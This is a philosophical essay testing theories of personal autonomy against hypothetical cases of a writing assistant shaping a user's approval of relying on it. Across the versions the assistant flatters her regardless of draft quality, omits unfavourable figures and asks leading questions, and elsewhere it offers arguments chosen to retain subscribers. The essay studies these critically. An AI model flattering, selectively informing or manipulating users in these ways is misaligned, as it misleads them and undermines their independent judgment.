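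### Christman's conditions of 1991

In that 1991 paper, Christman proposed that a person is autonomous with regard to a desire if:

1. she didn't resist the development of the desire when attending to how it developed, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance wasn't due to factors that inhibit self-reflection, or wouldn't have been;
3. the self-reflection involved is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

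Beth fails the first condition, since she would have fought the brainwashers if she had known what they were doing. Ann presumably passes.

Christman sets the standard of rationality low. A person's beliefs must not obviously contradict one another, and her preferences must be transitive, so that if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she also prefers tea to water. Self-deception is harder to define. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* gives the example of William, who believes he will be the next Proust. On one account, he is deceiving himself only if he also believes he won't be, and has intentionally brought himself to hold the pleasanter belief. Dana would be a little like William if she half knew her drafts were getting worse and asked the assistant her question because she could count on it to be nice. She would then fail the third condition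 mostly through her own doing.

Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, replied to Christman two years before he published the case of Beth. He agreed that history matters but denied that a good history is enough. In his example, Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful thought to become a heroin addict so that she can experience the effects directly. She succeeds. Later she concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and that she ought to get rid of the desire at once, but she can't. Although she is now a victim of the desire, she is still autonomous with regard to it on the 1991 conditions, because she never resisted its development.

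Mele distinguished between developing a desire autonomously, continuing to have it autonomously, and being autonomous about how it influences one's actions. He suggested that a person continues to have a desire autonomously only if they can shed it or do not rationally judge that shedding it would be best. He also noticed that Christman's rationality condition applied only to reflection on how the desire developed. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he wanted to require present rationality as well.

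In *Autonomous Agents*, Mele describes when someone has a value under compulsion. As Weimer reports it, this happens when, among other things, she acquired the value in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, and is practically unable to shed it as a result. Those capacities include assessing and revising her values, and identifying with values after informed, critical reflection. She is practically unable to shed a value if her psychology keeps her from bringing about the conditions in which she could, and those conditions won't arise some other way.

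Mele's condition describes Beth well. It probably doesn't describe Dana in version B, where she receives empty praise, even if the praise bypassed her capacities, because an evening with her old drafts might be enough to change her mind. The condition is only meant to be sufficient for compulsion, so failing to meet it doesn't show that Dana wasn't compelled. But Mele seems to have had in mind something much harder to change than an opinion about a writing assistant.

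Christman himself raises another difficulty in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), his reply to Mele. He says he might love being able to play the piano but hate his crotchety old teacher's methods. He would have resisted the lessons if he could, yet it seems wrong to say that his love of the piano isn't his own.

Christman's later work therefore focuses on how a person would regard the trait in light of its history, even if she dislikes the history itself. Someone can think that her parents were too strict and still accept the person she became. Christman contrasts this with a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because she was kidnapped and tortured, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disavow her devotion on finding this out, her autonomy is in question.

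The revised test handles Alice's case too, since she wants to be rid of her desire. But it may no longer exclude Beth. Weimer suspects that any test of this kind will have trouble with psychological twins, because how a person would react to her history depends on the values she has now. The new Beth could be furious with the dean and still want to keep her new life, much as Christman keeps the piano. The test excludes her only if the brainwashing would also distort her reflection.

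### The five conditions of 2009

Christman's fullest statement is in his book *The Politics of Persons* (2009). Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes it in full. A person is autonomous with regard to some characteristic if the following hold:

1. Competence: she can form effective intentions on the basis of the characteristic, and has the social, bodily, emotional and cognitive skills this takes.
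2. Capacity for reflection: she is generally able to reflect critically on the characteristic and on the other basic things that motivate her.
3. Hypothetical reflection: we imagine her engaging in sustained critical reflection on the characteristic, over a variety of conditions, in light of an adequate description of the historical processes that gave rise to it.
4. Non-alienation: after that reflection, she would not feel and judge that the characteristic has no place in an acceptable story of her own life.
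5. No distortion: nothing that distorts reflection constrains the reflection we are imagining.

The third and fourth conditions are the two halves of one "if … then" statement. They describe what would happen if the person reflected, whether or not she ever does, just as a fragile glass is one that would break if dropped. Christman also expects the reflection to be piecemeal. A person judges one trait at a time using the rest of her outlook, since nobody can step outside her whole self.

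Alienation, in Christman's sense, is a strong reaction. A person alienated from a trait feels bad about it, experiences it as a constraint, almost as an outside force, and wants to reject it and resist its effects. Mixed feelings don't count, and he thinks ironic acceptance of one's inner tensions is inevitable and perhaps healthy. He adds that an autonomous person must be able to change the traits she feels alienated from, though she need not be able to change all her traits. This is close to what Mele had asked for in Alice's case.

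Quante notes that Christman offers the five conditions as jointly sufficient for autonomy, so strictly, an attitude could fail one of them and still be autonomous. But Christman also says that a person is not autonomous with respect to parts of herself she would repudiate after reflecting on how they came about, so failing the fourth condition does count against an attitude being autonomous.

### Applying them to Dana

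The 2009 conditions cover "basic organizing values and commitments", which may not include Dana's approval of a writing assistant. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman includes any aspect of a person that is relevant to her identity, actions and choices, including her emotions, skills and knowledge. Dana's approval qualifies under this much wider reading.

Dana meets the first two conditions in both versions. She can act on her approval by opening the assistant every morning, and she showed that she can reflect on it by asking the question.

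The third condition requires an adequate description of how Dana came to approve. In version A, the dated comparison of her drafts, this is easy to give because she watched the process happen. In version B, "the assistant praised my writing" is true but inadequate, since it leaves out that the assistant would have praised anything she showed it. In version C, the one-sided figures, the description has to include the fact that the assistant left some figures out. Christman's wording doesn't settle whether it must also include what those figures were. It probably should, because otherwise Dana would know that something was missing but not whether it mattered.

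The reflection also has to hold up under a variety of conditions. Dana should consider her reliance on the assistant after a report has gone well, after her manager has sent one back, and perhaps when the assistant is out of service and she has to write a report herself.

Her approval in version A will most likely survive this, since she would learn nothing new about its history. But she could decide on a bad day that she doesn't want to be someone who relies on a machine to write, and then she would be alienated from her approval even though the assistant had treated her well. So an attitude can fail Christman's test without whoever influenced it being at fault.

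In version B the result depends on what sort of person Dana is. If she used to write short stories and still thinks of herself as a writer, she might feel foolish on learning that she had settled a question about her writing because of a compliment that everyone gets, and want to take her approval back. If reports are just a chore to her, she might say that she would have carried on with the assistant anyway, in which case she passes. The 1991 conditions would probably have been harder for her to meet. If she had noticed while reading the praise that it had nothing to do with her drafts, she would presumably have resisted its effect, even if she doesn't mind the result now.

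In version C Dana would very likely be angry with the assistant. Her anger alone isn't alienation, because she may feel about the assistant as Christman feels about his piano teacher. Alienation depends on whether she still wants to approve of the assistant. If the missing figures show that an unaided report now takes her twice as long as it did in the spring, and she cares about being able to manage alone, she will probably disown that approval. If they show only that she makes a few more typing errors, she may still approve of the assistant for reports but stop asking it about herself.

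The fifth condition requires that nothing distort any of this. The test would be poor, for instance, if the assistant prompted Dana while she reflected.

### When the attitude is partly a belief

A self-assessment is partly a belief. "My writing has improved" is true or false whatever Dana feels about it, but the discussion so far has treated her approval as something like a value. Christman's 1991 paper was mainly about preferences, and in a note he left open whether his model applies to the formation of beliefs. Two years later he extended the model to values, character traits and "many other cognitive and psychological states", and wrote that he hoped it would apply to them all.

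It may not be able to do so unchanged, because a person can lose her reason for a belief without feeling alienated from it. Suppose Dana believes that her kitchen is at 20 degrees because her thermometer reads 20, and then finds out that the needle has been stuck there for a year. She has lost her reason for the belief, but she needn't feel constrained by it or want to repudiate it as no part of her life story. Her kitchen may well be at 20 degrees. The philosopher John Pollock called this kind of discovery an undercutting defeater. It breaks the connection between a belief and the evidence for it, without showing that the belief is false.

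Like the reading on a stuck thermometer, the praise in version B does not depend on how well Dana writes. If she learned how she came to believe that she had improved, she would lose her justification for the belief but might not feel alienated from it. Alienation is especially unlikely when the belief is pleasant. Christman himself cites psychological research in which people credit themselves for their successes, blame circumstances for their failures and look for flaws in evidence that shows them in a bad light. Dana may therefore not be repelled by the idea that she writes well, in which case the test would not detect the problem with the praise.

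For beliefs, then, we need something like this in addition:

- If she knew how the belief arose, she would still have good enough reason to hold it, whether from that history or from somewhere else.

"From somewhere else" matters because a belief can have a bad start and acquire good support later. If the praise cheers Dana up so much that she rereads her drafts and finds that they have improved, her belief now has good support. A belief also doesn't lose its support merely because it has a cause. Dana thinks a report should open with its conclusion because a teacher once told her so. Learning where the belief came from gives her no reason to doubt it unless the teacher was a bad judge of reports.

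Version A meets the added condition, since its history consists of the evidence. Version C gives a mixed result. The figures are true, so Dana can go on believing that she finishes reports faster. But she can no longer conclude from them that relying on the assistant is good for her, because she had assumed they were a fair sample.

Someone still has to decide what counts as good enough reason, and by whose standards. Christman would probably object to an external standard. His 1991 paper rejects the idea that a desire is autonomous if there are objectively good reasons to identify with it, whatever the person knows or wants, because that separates autonomy from the judgments of real people. Others, such as Mogensen in *Once More Without Feeling*, build in somewhat more by assuming that an autonomous agent is suitably competent at finding out about the world, her options and their likely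 consequences. But Dana may be generally competent and still have been fooled this time.

A standard internal to Dana may be good enough here, even if she sincerely thinks warm replies are a sign of good writing. The reflection we are imagining gives her an adequate history, which includes the fact that the assistant's warmth didn't vary with the drafts. Once she knows that, she would have to be rather muddled to still think the warmth justified her judgment of her writing.

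It seems better to treat the added condition as a standard for beliefs than as a sixth condition of autonomy. Christman distinguishes two kinds of authority a person can have when she speaks for herself. She has epistemic authority if there is a settled truth about the matter and she is in the best position to know it. She has representational authority if she is the one entitled to state what she values, even though she may misunderstand her own motives. Dana has representational authority about whether she can live with depending on a tool. She has no special authority of either kind about whether her openings have improved, and a colleague who has read the drafts might know better.

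One of the two parts of an endorsement can therefore fail while the other survives. If Dana approves of the assistant because she thinks it has made her a better writer, she loses her reason for approving when she gives up that belief. She may still approve without the belief if her reason is that the assistant gives her evenings off.

### How much alienation, and whose reflection

Quante doubts that replacing identification with non-alienation achieved much. He finds "alienated" ambiguous in much the same way as "identify". Christman writes sometimes of alienation, sometimes of deep alienation, and in one place describes the alienated person as divided, conflicted and unable to present "a minimally settled sense of herself" to others.

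If only that extreme state counts, the test is too weak. Hardly any influence from an assistant would fail it, since people aren't devastated to learn that a chatbot flattered them. If any lack of full endorsement counts, the test is as demanding as the theory it replaced, and Dana would fail it over a passing regret. Quante points out that, between that state and full endorsement, a person may endorse a trait with reservations, mildly reject it, think it doesn't matter or put off deciding. He finds no criterion in Christman for where in this range autonomy ends.

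Christman gives at least part of an answer by describing alienation as actively wanting to reject and resist a trait, which is much stronger than regret and can happen without a breakdown. We could use that wish as the criterion and treat the inability to present a settled self as something that accompanies the worst cases. The short-story writer in version B would then count as alienated if she wanted to take back her approval, but not if she only winced. The line is still blurry, but it is usable, since I expect most people to know whether they want to take something back.

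Quante also questions why disliking a trait should make a person less autonomous. He argues that someone who examines herself and reaches a negative verdict is governing herself as much as someone who reaches a favourable one. He thinks deep alienation is incompatible with autonomy because of its disabling effects, not because the verdict is negative. Christman can reply with the example of an unwilling addict, who sees what is wrong with his life but can't resist his cravings. The addict may be autonomous in judging his cravings to be bad, even though the cravings themselves aren't autonomous. Quante would say that the addict's real problem is that he can't get rid of them.

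That exchange doesn't quite settle Dana's case, because she would drop her approval if she knew where it came from. The problem is that she keeps acting on it because she doesn't know, which is why Christman required more than a capacity to reflect.

If Dana doesn't carry out the imagined reflection herself, someone else has to work out how it would go, and Quante asks what standard that person should use. If they use Dana's own psychology, they carry over whatever is wrong with it, so she may not be alienated when she should be. If they use general assumptions about what people want, they lose the connection with her particular life, which was the reason for bringing in her history.

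Christman bases the test on Dana's own psychology. He calls it "purely subjective" and says it takes the person's own point of view. He can use the fifth condition, which rules out distorted reflection, to cover cases in which she ought to be alienated but isn't. Quante anticipates this reply and objects that the fifth condition would then be decisive. That seems right, but it is an objection to treating non-alienation as the whole account, and Christman proposed the conditions as a set.

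The reviewer of *The Politics of Persons* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that, if imagined reflection is enough, a person who had never asked herself how to live could count as fully autonomous, provided that she wouldn't be alienated if she did ask. He thinks autonomy requires at least some actual reflection. He also worries that other people could decide on her behalf whether she is autonomous, although Christman insists that people should speak for themselves.

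This worry is practical for assistants, because a company could announce, without ever asking its users, that they would be happy with how the product influences them if they thought about it. Christman could answer that the test sets a condition that has to be true of Dana, but doesn't give anyone else the right to declare it true. Even so, the best way to find out what she would think after reflecting on an accurate history is usually to give her that history and let her reflect.

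### Presuming autonomy until there is a challenge

Quante proposes that we give up the search for a complete list of conditions for autonomy and presume that people are autonomous unless someone gives sufficient reason to doubt it in a particular case. He calls this a default-and-challenge model. Philosophers and scientists would then study what undermines autonomy, and nobody would have to show that a person's attitudes had passed a test before treating them as hers. We can't be sure we have thought of every possible challenge, but Quante doesn't see this as grounds for general doubt, since ordinary respect for other people's decisions rests partly on trust.

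This is attractive in Dana's case, because she shouldn't have to produce the history of an opinion whenever she expresses it. It also requires little change to Christman's conditions, which could serve as a list of possible challenges. Evidence that the assistant praises every user would be a challenge to her approval in version B, and evidence of the missing figures would be one in version C, but nobody would have grounds for a challenge in version A.

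The weakness is that someone has to notice a reason to challenge the user's approval. Dana in version B has no such reason, and the harder an influence is to detect, the longer the presumption stands. Other people could raise the challenge for her, for example by testing how the assistant responds to bad drafts. One such test would be relevant to every user's approval.

Our purpose in presuming her autonomy also matters. If the question is whether her employer may take the assistant away for her own good, it is reasonable to presume that her approval is her own and make the employer argue otherwise. But we presume this out of respect for her right to approve, so the presumption doesn't help the company show that her approval is evidence that the assistant is good for people.

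## When the assistant also shapes the user's reflection

In version D, the assistant only asks Dana leading questions. It asks about her progress since the spring and how it felt to send off her last report, and it asks, "Don't good professionals use good tools?" She answers truthfully and talks herself into approving of her reliance.

Suppose she then applies Christman's test and thinks about how she came to approve. She remembers the successes the questions brought to mind, compares herself with professionals who use good tools, and asks again what has improved since the spring. She finds nothing she wants to disown, but the assistant supplied much of what she used in that reflection.

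Christman discusses a case from Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure* in which reflection makes someone understand himself less well. Jude loves his cousin Sue and breaks into a cold sweat at the thought of her leaving. But he is still married and grew up with firm Christian ideas about fidelity. When he reflects on his feelings, he decides they are only a relative's friendly concern. Dana could make a smaller mistake of this kind. If she felt a little flat after sending her last report, she might remember the feeling as relief because relief fits the assistant's questions better.

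### The circularity as an argument

The worry about version D can be set out like this:

1. On Christman's test, Dana's approval is her own only if she wouldn't disown it after undistorted reflection on how it arose.
2. She can reflect only with the standards, memories and questions she has.
3. The assistant helped to form these.
4. Reflection can't test an influence that helped to form what the person reflects with.
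5. So Dana's reflection can't test the assistant's influence on her approval.

Christman accepts something like premise 2, since he thinks nobody can step outside her whole self to inspect it. Premise 3 just describes version D. A defender of the test should deny premise 4. Dana's parents and teachers also helped to form her standards, so if premise 4 were true, she could never judge her upbringing. Yet people do reject the religion they grew up in, sometimes because it taught them to be honest and they no longer believe it. Similarly, if the assistant taught Dana in February what a well-structured report looks like, she could use that knowledge in August to notice that the assistant's drafts are padded.

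Premise 4 is more plausible if it is weakened to the claim that reflection can't test an influence that would lead to the same verdict whatever there was to find. Within the conversation, version D comes close to being such an influence, since its questions don't depend on Dana's drafts and she could easily have given the same answers if the drafts had got worse. It's less clear that the influence would hold the next day, when she might remember being unable to get past her first paragraph one afternoon in June while the service was down.

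The defender could also say that Christman's test concerns imagined reflection, so we can imagine Dana without the assistant's influence. But it's hard to say how much of that influence to remove. Removing only the latest conversation leaves the effects of all the earlier ones. If we remove six months, we are consulting the Dana of last spring, who knew less about structure and had no reliance to approve of, and we lose the good teaching along with the leading questions. To remove only the leading questions, we would already need to know which influences distort reflection.

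### Why another round of reflection doesn't help

Dana could reflect on her standards as well. She would consider where she got the idea that good professionals use good tools, and judge it by a further standard, perhaps that people should do whatever works. But the assistant may have encouraged that standard too, so she would need to reflect again to certify it. Either this continues forever, or it stops at a standard she hasn't certified. If an uncertified standard is good enough there, it's unclear why it wasn't good enough at the start.

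Knowing the full history doesn't stop the regress either. In 1980, the philosopher Robert Young proposed that people are autonomous if, once they become aware of how society formed their desires, they can either shed those desires or identify with them. In a note to *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman objects that conditioning could be strong enough to make a person identify with a desire even after she learns its source. A coherent outlook doesn't guarantee autonomy either, since thorough conditioning can produce one, and the conditioned person will then keep developing her life as her brainwashers directed unless someone interferes.

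A similar problem arises without a manipulator. Ayob (2019), in *Delusions and Personal Autonomy*, distinguishes two ways serious mental illness might impair self-direction, according to theories that rely on reflective endorsement. It can affect the feelings and desires that a person would otherwise govern through reflection, as with the unwilling addict, or it can affect the reflective stance itself. Asking someone to reflect harder is a reasonable response to the first problem but not to the second.

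Christman stops the regress by placing a condition on the reflection instead of requiring another reflection. No distorting factor may "guarantee that the self-appraisal in question has a particular result". His examples are drugs that prevent settled concentration, torture or intimidation that keeps a person from considering alternatives, and an education that severely limits her chances to raise questions. Nobody has to endorse the absence of a drug, because whether she has taken it is a fact that someone else can check.

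We would be begging the question if we called an influence distorting merely because it led Dana to approve of relying on a machine. Christman's examples avoid this because each describes something that interferes with thinking and could just as easily produce disapproval. The word "guarantee" needs some care, though, because people can reliably reach the same verdict without their reflection being distorted. A mother who loves her children will probably reach the same verdict about them however often she reflects. She can imagine a life without them and not want it, whereas someone under intimidation may never imagine the alternative.

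So perhaps a factor distorts reflection if it keeps a person from raising or pursuing a relevant question. This standard requires a view about which questions are relevant, though not about which verdict is right. Dana's reflection isn't distorted just because she never considered writing her reports in verse. For the factual part of her approval, the relevant questions are about her drafts. For the part that depends on her values, they seem to be the questions that her other concerns give her reason to ask. If she used to write short stories, for example, she has reason to ask what she is losing. The standard therefore isn't entirely neutral, but most of its content comes from Dana.

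The clause works less well for gentle influences. Leading questions don't prevent Dana from thinking about anything, so on a strict reading version D passes. On a loose reading, a friend distorts her reflection whenever he changes the subject. Christman says the condition needs refining, because everyone's self-reflection is distorted in systematic ways. It seems best to treat distortion as a matter of degree. One leading conversation probably does little, but if Dana has had one every month and has stopped asking herself any other questions, her reflection is much more distorted.

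Someone can help a person reflect without distorting the reflection. *Autonomy and Personal History* allows that some people may need therapy to be autonomous, because they can't reflect on their motives without it. Christman also argues that for any process we think subverts autonomy, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. Dana might decide that on bad days she wants an encouraging coach who asks easy questions. If she made that decision with a clear head, version D could be an expression of her autonomy. If an earlier set of leading questions produced the decision, the same problem arises for that decision.

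A more radical response is to stop relying on reflection. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* argues that no procedure of rational reflection makes a person autonomous, because undemanding procedures face counterexamples and demanding ones exclude too many people. On this view, a person is autonomous when her actions come from her substantive commitments. That would stop the regress, but it wouldn't help Dana if an assistant that can shape her standards can also shape her commitments.

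### Losing trust in one's own judgment

An influence can also damage a person's confidence in applying her standards without changing the standards themselves. The best-known case comes from Paul Benson's paper *Free Agency and Self-Worth* (1994). In Allen's retelling (*Free Agency and Self-Esteem*, 2008), a respected Victorian psychologist attributes his wife's "hysteria" to cognitive deficiencies, when the cause is emotional trauma. Experts at the time generally accept such diagnoses. His wife loses confidence in her decisions, feels unworthy to act in front of other people and starts avoiding them.

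This case is a problem for the first test. Her husband gave her a sincere opinion based on the accepted science of the day, and she could presumably have looked it up and found the same view in books. But once she accepted the diagnosis, scrutiny was of little use to her, because she could attribute any objection she thought of to her condition.

Christman's test also has trouble with this case. When the woman reflects on how she came to distrust herself, she finds that a competent man reasoned honestly from what everyone believed, so she has no obvious reason to disown her self-distrust. Benson concludes that theories like Christman's, which put no limits on what an autonomous person may think or want, wrongly count her as free.

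Allen defends such theories by asking whether she would still accept how she came to her view if she knew that the diagnosis was wrong. Presumably she wouldn't. But not every decision based on a mistake is unfree, since people who take an umbrella because of a bad forecast don't lose any liberty. Allen answers that a person needs to know only the facts that bear on how her deliberative skills are working. He thinks these skills depend on primary self-esteem, his term for the ability to evaluate one's own abilities, character and conduct. Unlike the forecast, the diagnosis damages this ability.

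Benson replied to Allen in correspondence that the woman still has her skills and has only stopped trusting herself to use them. Allen doesn't think this helps much, because the woman would be able to make some decisions, such as whom to spend time with, if she trusted herself.

Allen's repair seems right as a definition, but it makes the test hard to use. The woman's history now has to include the fact that the diagnosis was wrong, which nobody around her knew. The test also relies on a view about what is true, though this is less objectionable because the view concerns how well she can reason and leaves open what she should conclude. The damage doesn't require a falsehood, either. Allen says that someone can destroy a person's ability to evaluate herself by constantly pointing out her real faults and suggesting that she can never correct them.

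Benson's own solution, in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy* (2011), is to add a requirement about how people regard themselves. He says that people may be less autonomous if they don't see themselves as competent to answer for their conduct, or as worthy of doing so. He calls this a "weakly substantive" view, because it requires a certain attitude to oneself but doesn't dictate what else to value. Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, doubts that this differs sharply from the neutral theories, because nearly all of them require competences that severe self-doubt could disable. If she is right, Christman's best reply seems to be that the woman fails his conditions about competence and the ability to reflect, whether or not she would disown anything.

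Suppose Dana's assistant tells her that people who draft with AI often misjudge their own writing, so she shouldn't rely on her feeling that her drafts are improving. This could be true, and it would be useful higher-order evidence. But its effect on her depends largely on what the assistant does next. If it suggests giving a colleague two unlabelled drafts to compare, she can find out how far to trust her own judgment. If it offers to judge all her drafts from now on, she loses her own judgment as a check on the assistant and has nothing to replace it.

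### Comparison with gaslighting

Both tests deal easily with the 1944 film *Gaslight*. A husband tricks his wife into thinking she is losing her mind, so that she won't realize he is after something valuable hidden in her house. The evidence he gives her is fake, and she would disown her self-doubt as soon as she learned where it came from. Benson's case is harder because the psychologist isn't deceiving anyone.

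The two husbands may differ less sharply than this suggests. Kirk-Giannini, in *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*, holds that people can gaslight someone without intending to. He recommends that people ask themselves whether they are in a position to know better before they challenge another person's interpretation of her own experience. Bagnoli (2023), in *Normative Isolation*, describes gaslighters who mean to dominate their victims and then come to believe their own lie that they are doing it for the victims' sake. She also treats the victim's acquiescence as a necessary part of gaslighting, so the wife could sincerely agree with the diagnosis and still have been gaslit.

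Kirk-Giannini's question is useful for assessing assistants because it doesn't depend on their having intentions. Dana's assistant may be more reliable than she is about whether her commas are correct, but it's very unlikely to be more reliable about whether writing now feels like a chore to her, and it would have poor grounds for telling her that she only imagines that feeling.

### Trusting oneself too much

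Allen thinks flattery can do similar damage. He imagines a supervisor who gets an insecure employee to do a menial task by regularly telling him he is the only person in the department who can do it properly. At first the employee only loses the desire to reconsider his picture of himself. He can remain free as long as he can still revise it. But if he goes long enough without examining himself, he may lose that ability.

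An inflated self-opinion is harder for Christman's test to detect than self-doubt. If the assistant has convinced Dana that she has an excellent eye for structure, she will judge her own drafts to be good and take this as further evidence of her excellent eye. She won't feel alienated from that belief. She also lacks the reason a self-doubting user has to ask someone else, although that user may only ask the assistant. Experiments are needed to find out how often real assistants inflate users' opinions of themselves, but a user's contentment on reflection wouldn't be good evidence that her assistant hadn't inflated hers.

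Westlund also says that excessive confidence could undermine autonomy, because it may leave someone without the humility to take criticism seriously. So an assistant that builds users' confidence also has to leave them able to become less confident in response to criticism.

### Wanting what is left

Dana may do some of the shaping herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Jon Elster's standard example of an adaptive preference is the fox who finds he can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Elster distinguishes this from learning because it happens unconsciously, and its purpose is to avoid the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. After six months with the assistant, Dana might find that writing a report alone is slow and unpleasant, and decide that she never much cared about writing. The assistant's third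 question would make this easier by giving her a respectable reason for no longer caring.

The philosopher Ben Colburn agrees with Elster that such preferences undermine autonomy, but thinks Elster hasn't adequately explained why. Colburn argues that they involve *covert* influence, meaning that what explains the preference can do so only while the person is unaware of it. The fox can't coherently think, "These grapes are sour because I can't reach them." But if Dana openly decides to want less and says, "I don't have time to stay good at this, so I'm letting it go," she already knows what explains her new preference.

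Colburn's criterion helps with the circularity because it depends only on whether the explanation of Dana's preference would stop working if she knew it, not on whether she approves or what she ought to want. The explanation probably would stop working if she has been telling herself that she never cared, especially if she still has a drawer full of short stories.

But the criterion doesn't seem to cover conditioning strong enough to persist after the person learns its source. It may also miss milder influences that are in plain view. Benson's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is an eighteen-year-old student who does well in her studies and has many friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She could know exactly where fashion norms come from and still judge herself by them. Benson used such cases to argue against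 Christman's 1991 conditions, since the student wouldn't have resisted these norms even if she had seen herself acquiring them. The later test does a little better, because she might come to feel alienated from norms she didn't resist, though she won't if they are ingrained deeply enough.

### Reflecting away from the assistant

The simplest remedy is for Dana to close the chat window and think about her reliance somewhere else, ideally after writing a report without the assistant so that she has something new to think about. The assistant then can't steer each step, and she has time for questions that never came up in the conversation. But she still has the questions she already absorbed, and like Christman's conditioned person, she may continue along the same lines without further prompting.

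Dana can partly correct for this by deliberately looking for alternatives. The philosopher Diana Meyers discusses education programmes for women in communities that practise genital cutting. According to the encyclopedia, one programme invited the women to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but lived in other cultures. This was an outside influence on their reflection too, but it gave them more to compare their own lives with. Dana could ask how colleagues who write everything themselves feel about it, or what would persuade her to use the assistant less.

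Reflection also has costs. Christman describes someone who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her marriage. Even if she has decided she is more committed than ever, her partner may be shocked and the relationship may suffer. People can likewise weaken their own commitments by questioning them. If Dana becomes uneasy after a weekend of examining her reliance, she might have discovered a problem, or the examining itself might have caused the unease.

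### Other people and a written record

A colleague can judge Dana's drafts by standards that didn't come from her assistant, and he may remember things she doesn't, such as how quickly she used to write. Consulting him addresses the circularity more directly than reflecting alone, but only if his judgment is independent. If he uses the same assistant and has absorbed the same ideas about good tools, his agreement adds little. Asking more people may not help either, since the woman in Benson's case could have asked every expert in London and heard the same diagnosis.

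Other people may also disagree with Dana about whether her approval is her own. They could be right about the assistant's influence and still disrespect her by overruling her. Lee argues that such disagreements are easier to handle if we think of autonomy as involving dialogue. On that approach, Dana's colleague should raise his doubts with her and listen to her answer before he decides that her approval is the assistant's rather than her own.

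A record of Dana's conversations would help her remember them. She could read back over six months and see that the assistant never asked what she had become worse at. The record would also supply some of the history that Christman's test requires. But it wouldn't show whether the assistant writes the same things to everyone. She would still have to interpret it by her present standards, and if she asked the assistant to summarize it because it was too long, the assistant would again be influencing her reflection. A record also wouldn't help much with an influence that persists even when she knows its source.

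### Being ready to answer for a commitment

Andrea Westlund's theory of autonomy relies less on what a person would conclude alone. In her view, an autonomous person is disposed to hold herself answerable to outside criticism of the commitments that guide her actions. Westlund developed the theory partly in response to Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves cities for his job and hardly forms interests of her own. Theories based on identification count the wife as autonomous because she identifies wholeheartedly with this role.

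In a 2011 symposium on Westlund's work, Christman asks why answerability should require other people. If its purpose is to make sure that we have good reasons for our commitments, he says, we could answer to a machine cleverly programmed to ask the right questions. In Version D the machine asks the wrong ones, but Christman's remark suggests that an assistant could help Dana by asking what she does worse now, or what her colleagues would say against her reasons. She would still need some way to tell whether its questions were the right ones.

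Westlund replies that answerability is more than skill at assessing reasons. A deeply deferential person may be able to construct arguments and answer objections, but she doesn't expect herself to. When others challenge her commitments, she hears the challenge as addressed through her to someone else. Dana could easily end up in this position. If a colleague emails to ask why she relies on the assistant so much, and she pastes his question into the chat window and sends him the reply, she hasn't answered for her reliance on it, even if the reply is excellent.

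If Dana holds herself answerable, Westlund would say that she has "domesticated" the influences that formed her approval, because they are now open to her review. Answerability avoids the regress because it is a disposition, which doesn't need another reflection to certify it. Dana has to be open to the possibility that she can't defend her approval, but she doesn't have to win every argument, and she could be autonomous even if nobody ever challenged her approval.

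James Rocha, another contributor to the symposium, worries that this is too permissive. Someone may have internalized sexist or racist values so thoroughly that she can defend them against any objection, even though they are directed at people like her. Westlund replies that a person who can't entertain the possibility of being mistaken isn't answerable, however well she argues. That excludes the most rigid cases, but not someone who takes objections seriously and is never persuaded. The chapter *Answerability* also criticizes the view, arguing that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but isn't enough for autonomy. One could accept this and still value Dana's answerability because it gives her colleague a way to raise the questions the assistant left out. But he may not think of them, and answerability wouldn't help the woman in Benson's case as long as she felt unworthy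 to reply.

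## Cases in which the two tests disagree

Suppose Dana decides to write a page every morning without the assistant's help. She already knows why she should, so she doesn't want arguments. She asks the assistant to send her a cheerful message at eight o'clock, because a better mood makes her more likely to start. The messages work, but they fail the first test because they give her no reasons to weigh. They pass Christman's test, since she would be very unlikely to disown an influence she asked for.

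A few months later she thinks about cancelling her subscription. The assistant gives her three sound arguments for keeping it, and she checks them, finds them convincing and stays. Then she learns that the company has the assistant pick whichever arguments are most likely to stop a customer from leaving. The arguments are still sound, but she wants to reverse her decision.

The table lists these two cases alongside those where the tests agree. It covers influence on Dana's motives as well as her judgments.

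| | Dana would not disown the result | Dana would disown the result |
|---|---|---|
| Engages her reason | The dated comparison of her drafts (version A) | Sound arguments for staying subscribed, which the company selected to keep customers |
| Bypasses her reason | Cheerful messages that she asked for | Empty praise (version B), if she still thinks of herself as a writer |

### Encouragement that she asked for

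Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* allows that some people autonomously want an unusual process to form their choices, and Dana is one of them. *Seduction* (2007) makes the related point that the irrationality of people who enjoy being seduced may be merely "local" and fit well enough into a larger life plan. Dana plans to keep writing, and being a little more cheerful at eight in the morning than the facts warrant does not harm that plan.

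In *Autonomy and Manipulation*, Aylsworth uses Christman's 1991 conditions to defend some persuasive advertising. In one of his examples, Samantha has tried everything to quit smoking and goes to a hypnotist, who gets her to quit by playing on an unconscious fear or desire. Critics who object to any influence that bypasses a person's rational faculties would have to say that the hypnotist undermined her autonomy. Aylsworth finds this implausible, because she chose the treatment and it helped her do what she wanted.

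Gorin describes a depressed patient whose doctor uses a framing effect to get her to decide as she would if she were well. Gorin calls the framing a kind of proxy for the patient's rational capacities, because it does what depression keeps them from doing. Dana also has good reason to do what the messages get her to do, but her capacities don't need a proxy because she is merely reluctant on cold mornings, not ill.

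Dana, however, asked for the influence, and her consent excuses the assistant. Gorin doesn't say that the patient asked, so the doctor's excuse is the patient's incapacity. Relying on that excuse would be risky for an assistant, because a few gloomy messages are poor evidence that a user is severely depressed, and a request is much easier to verify.

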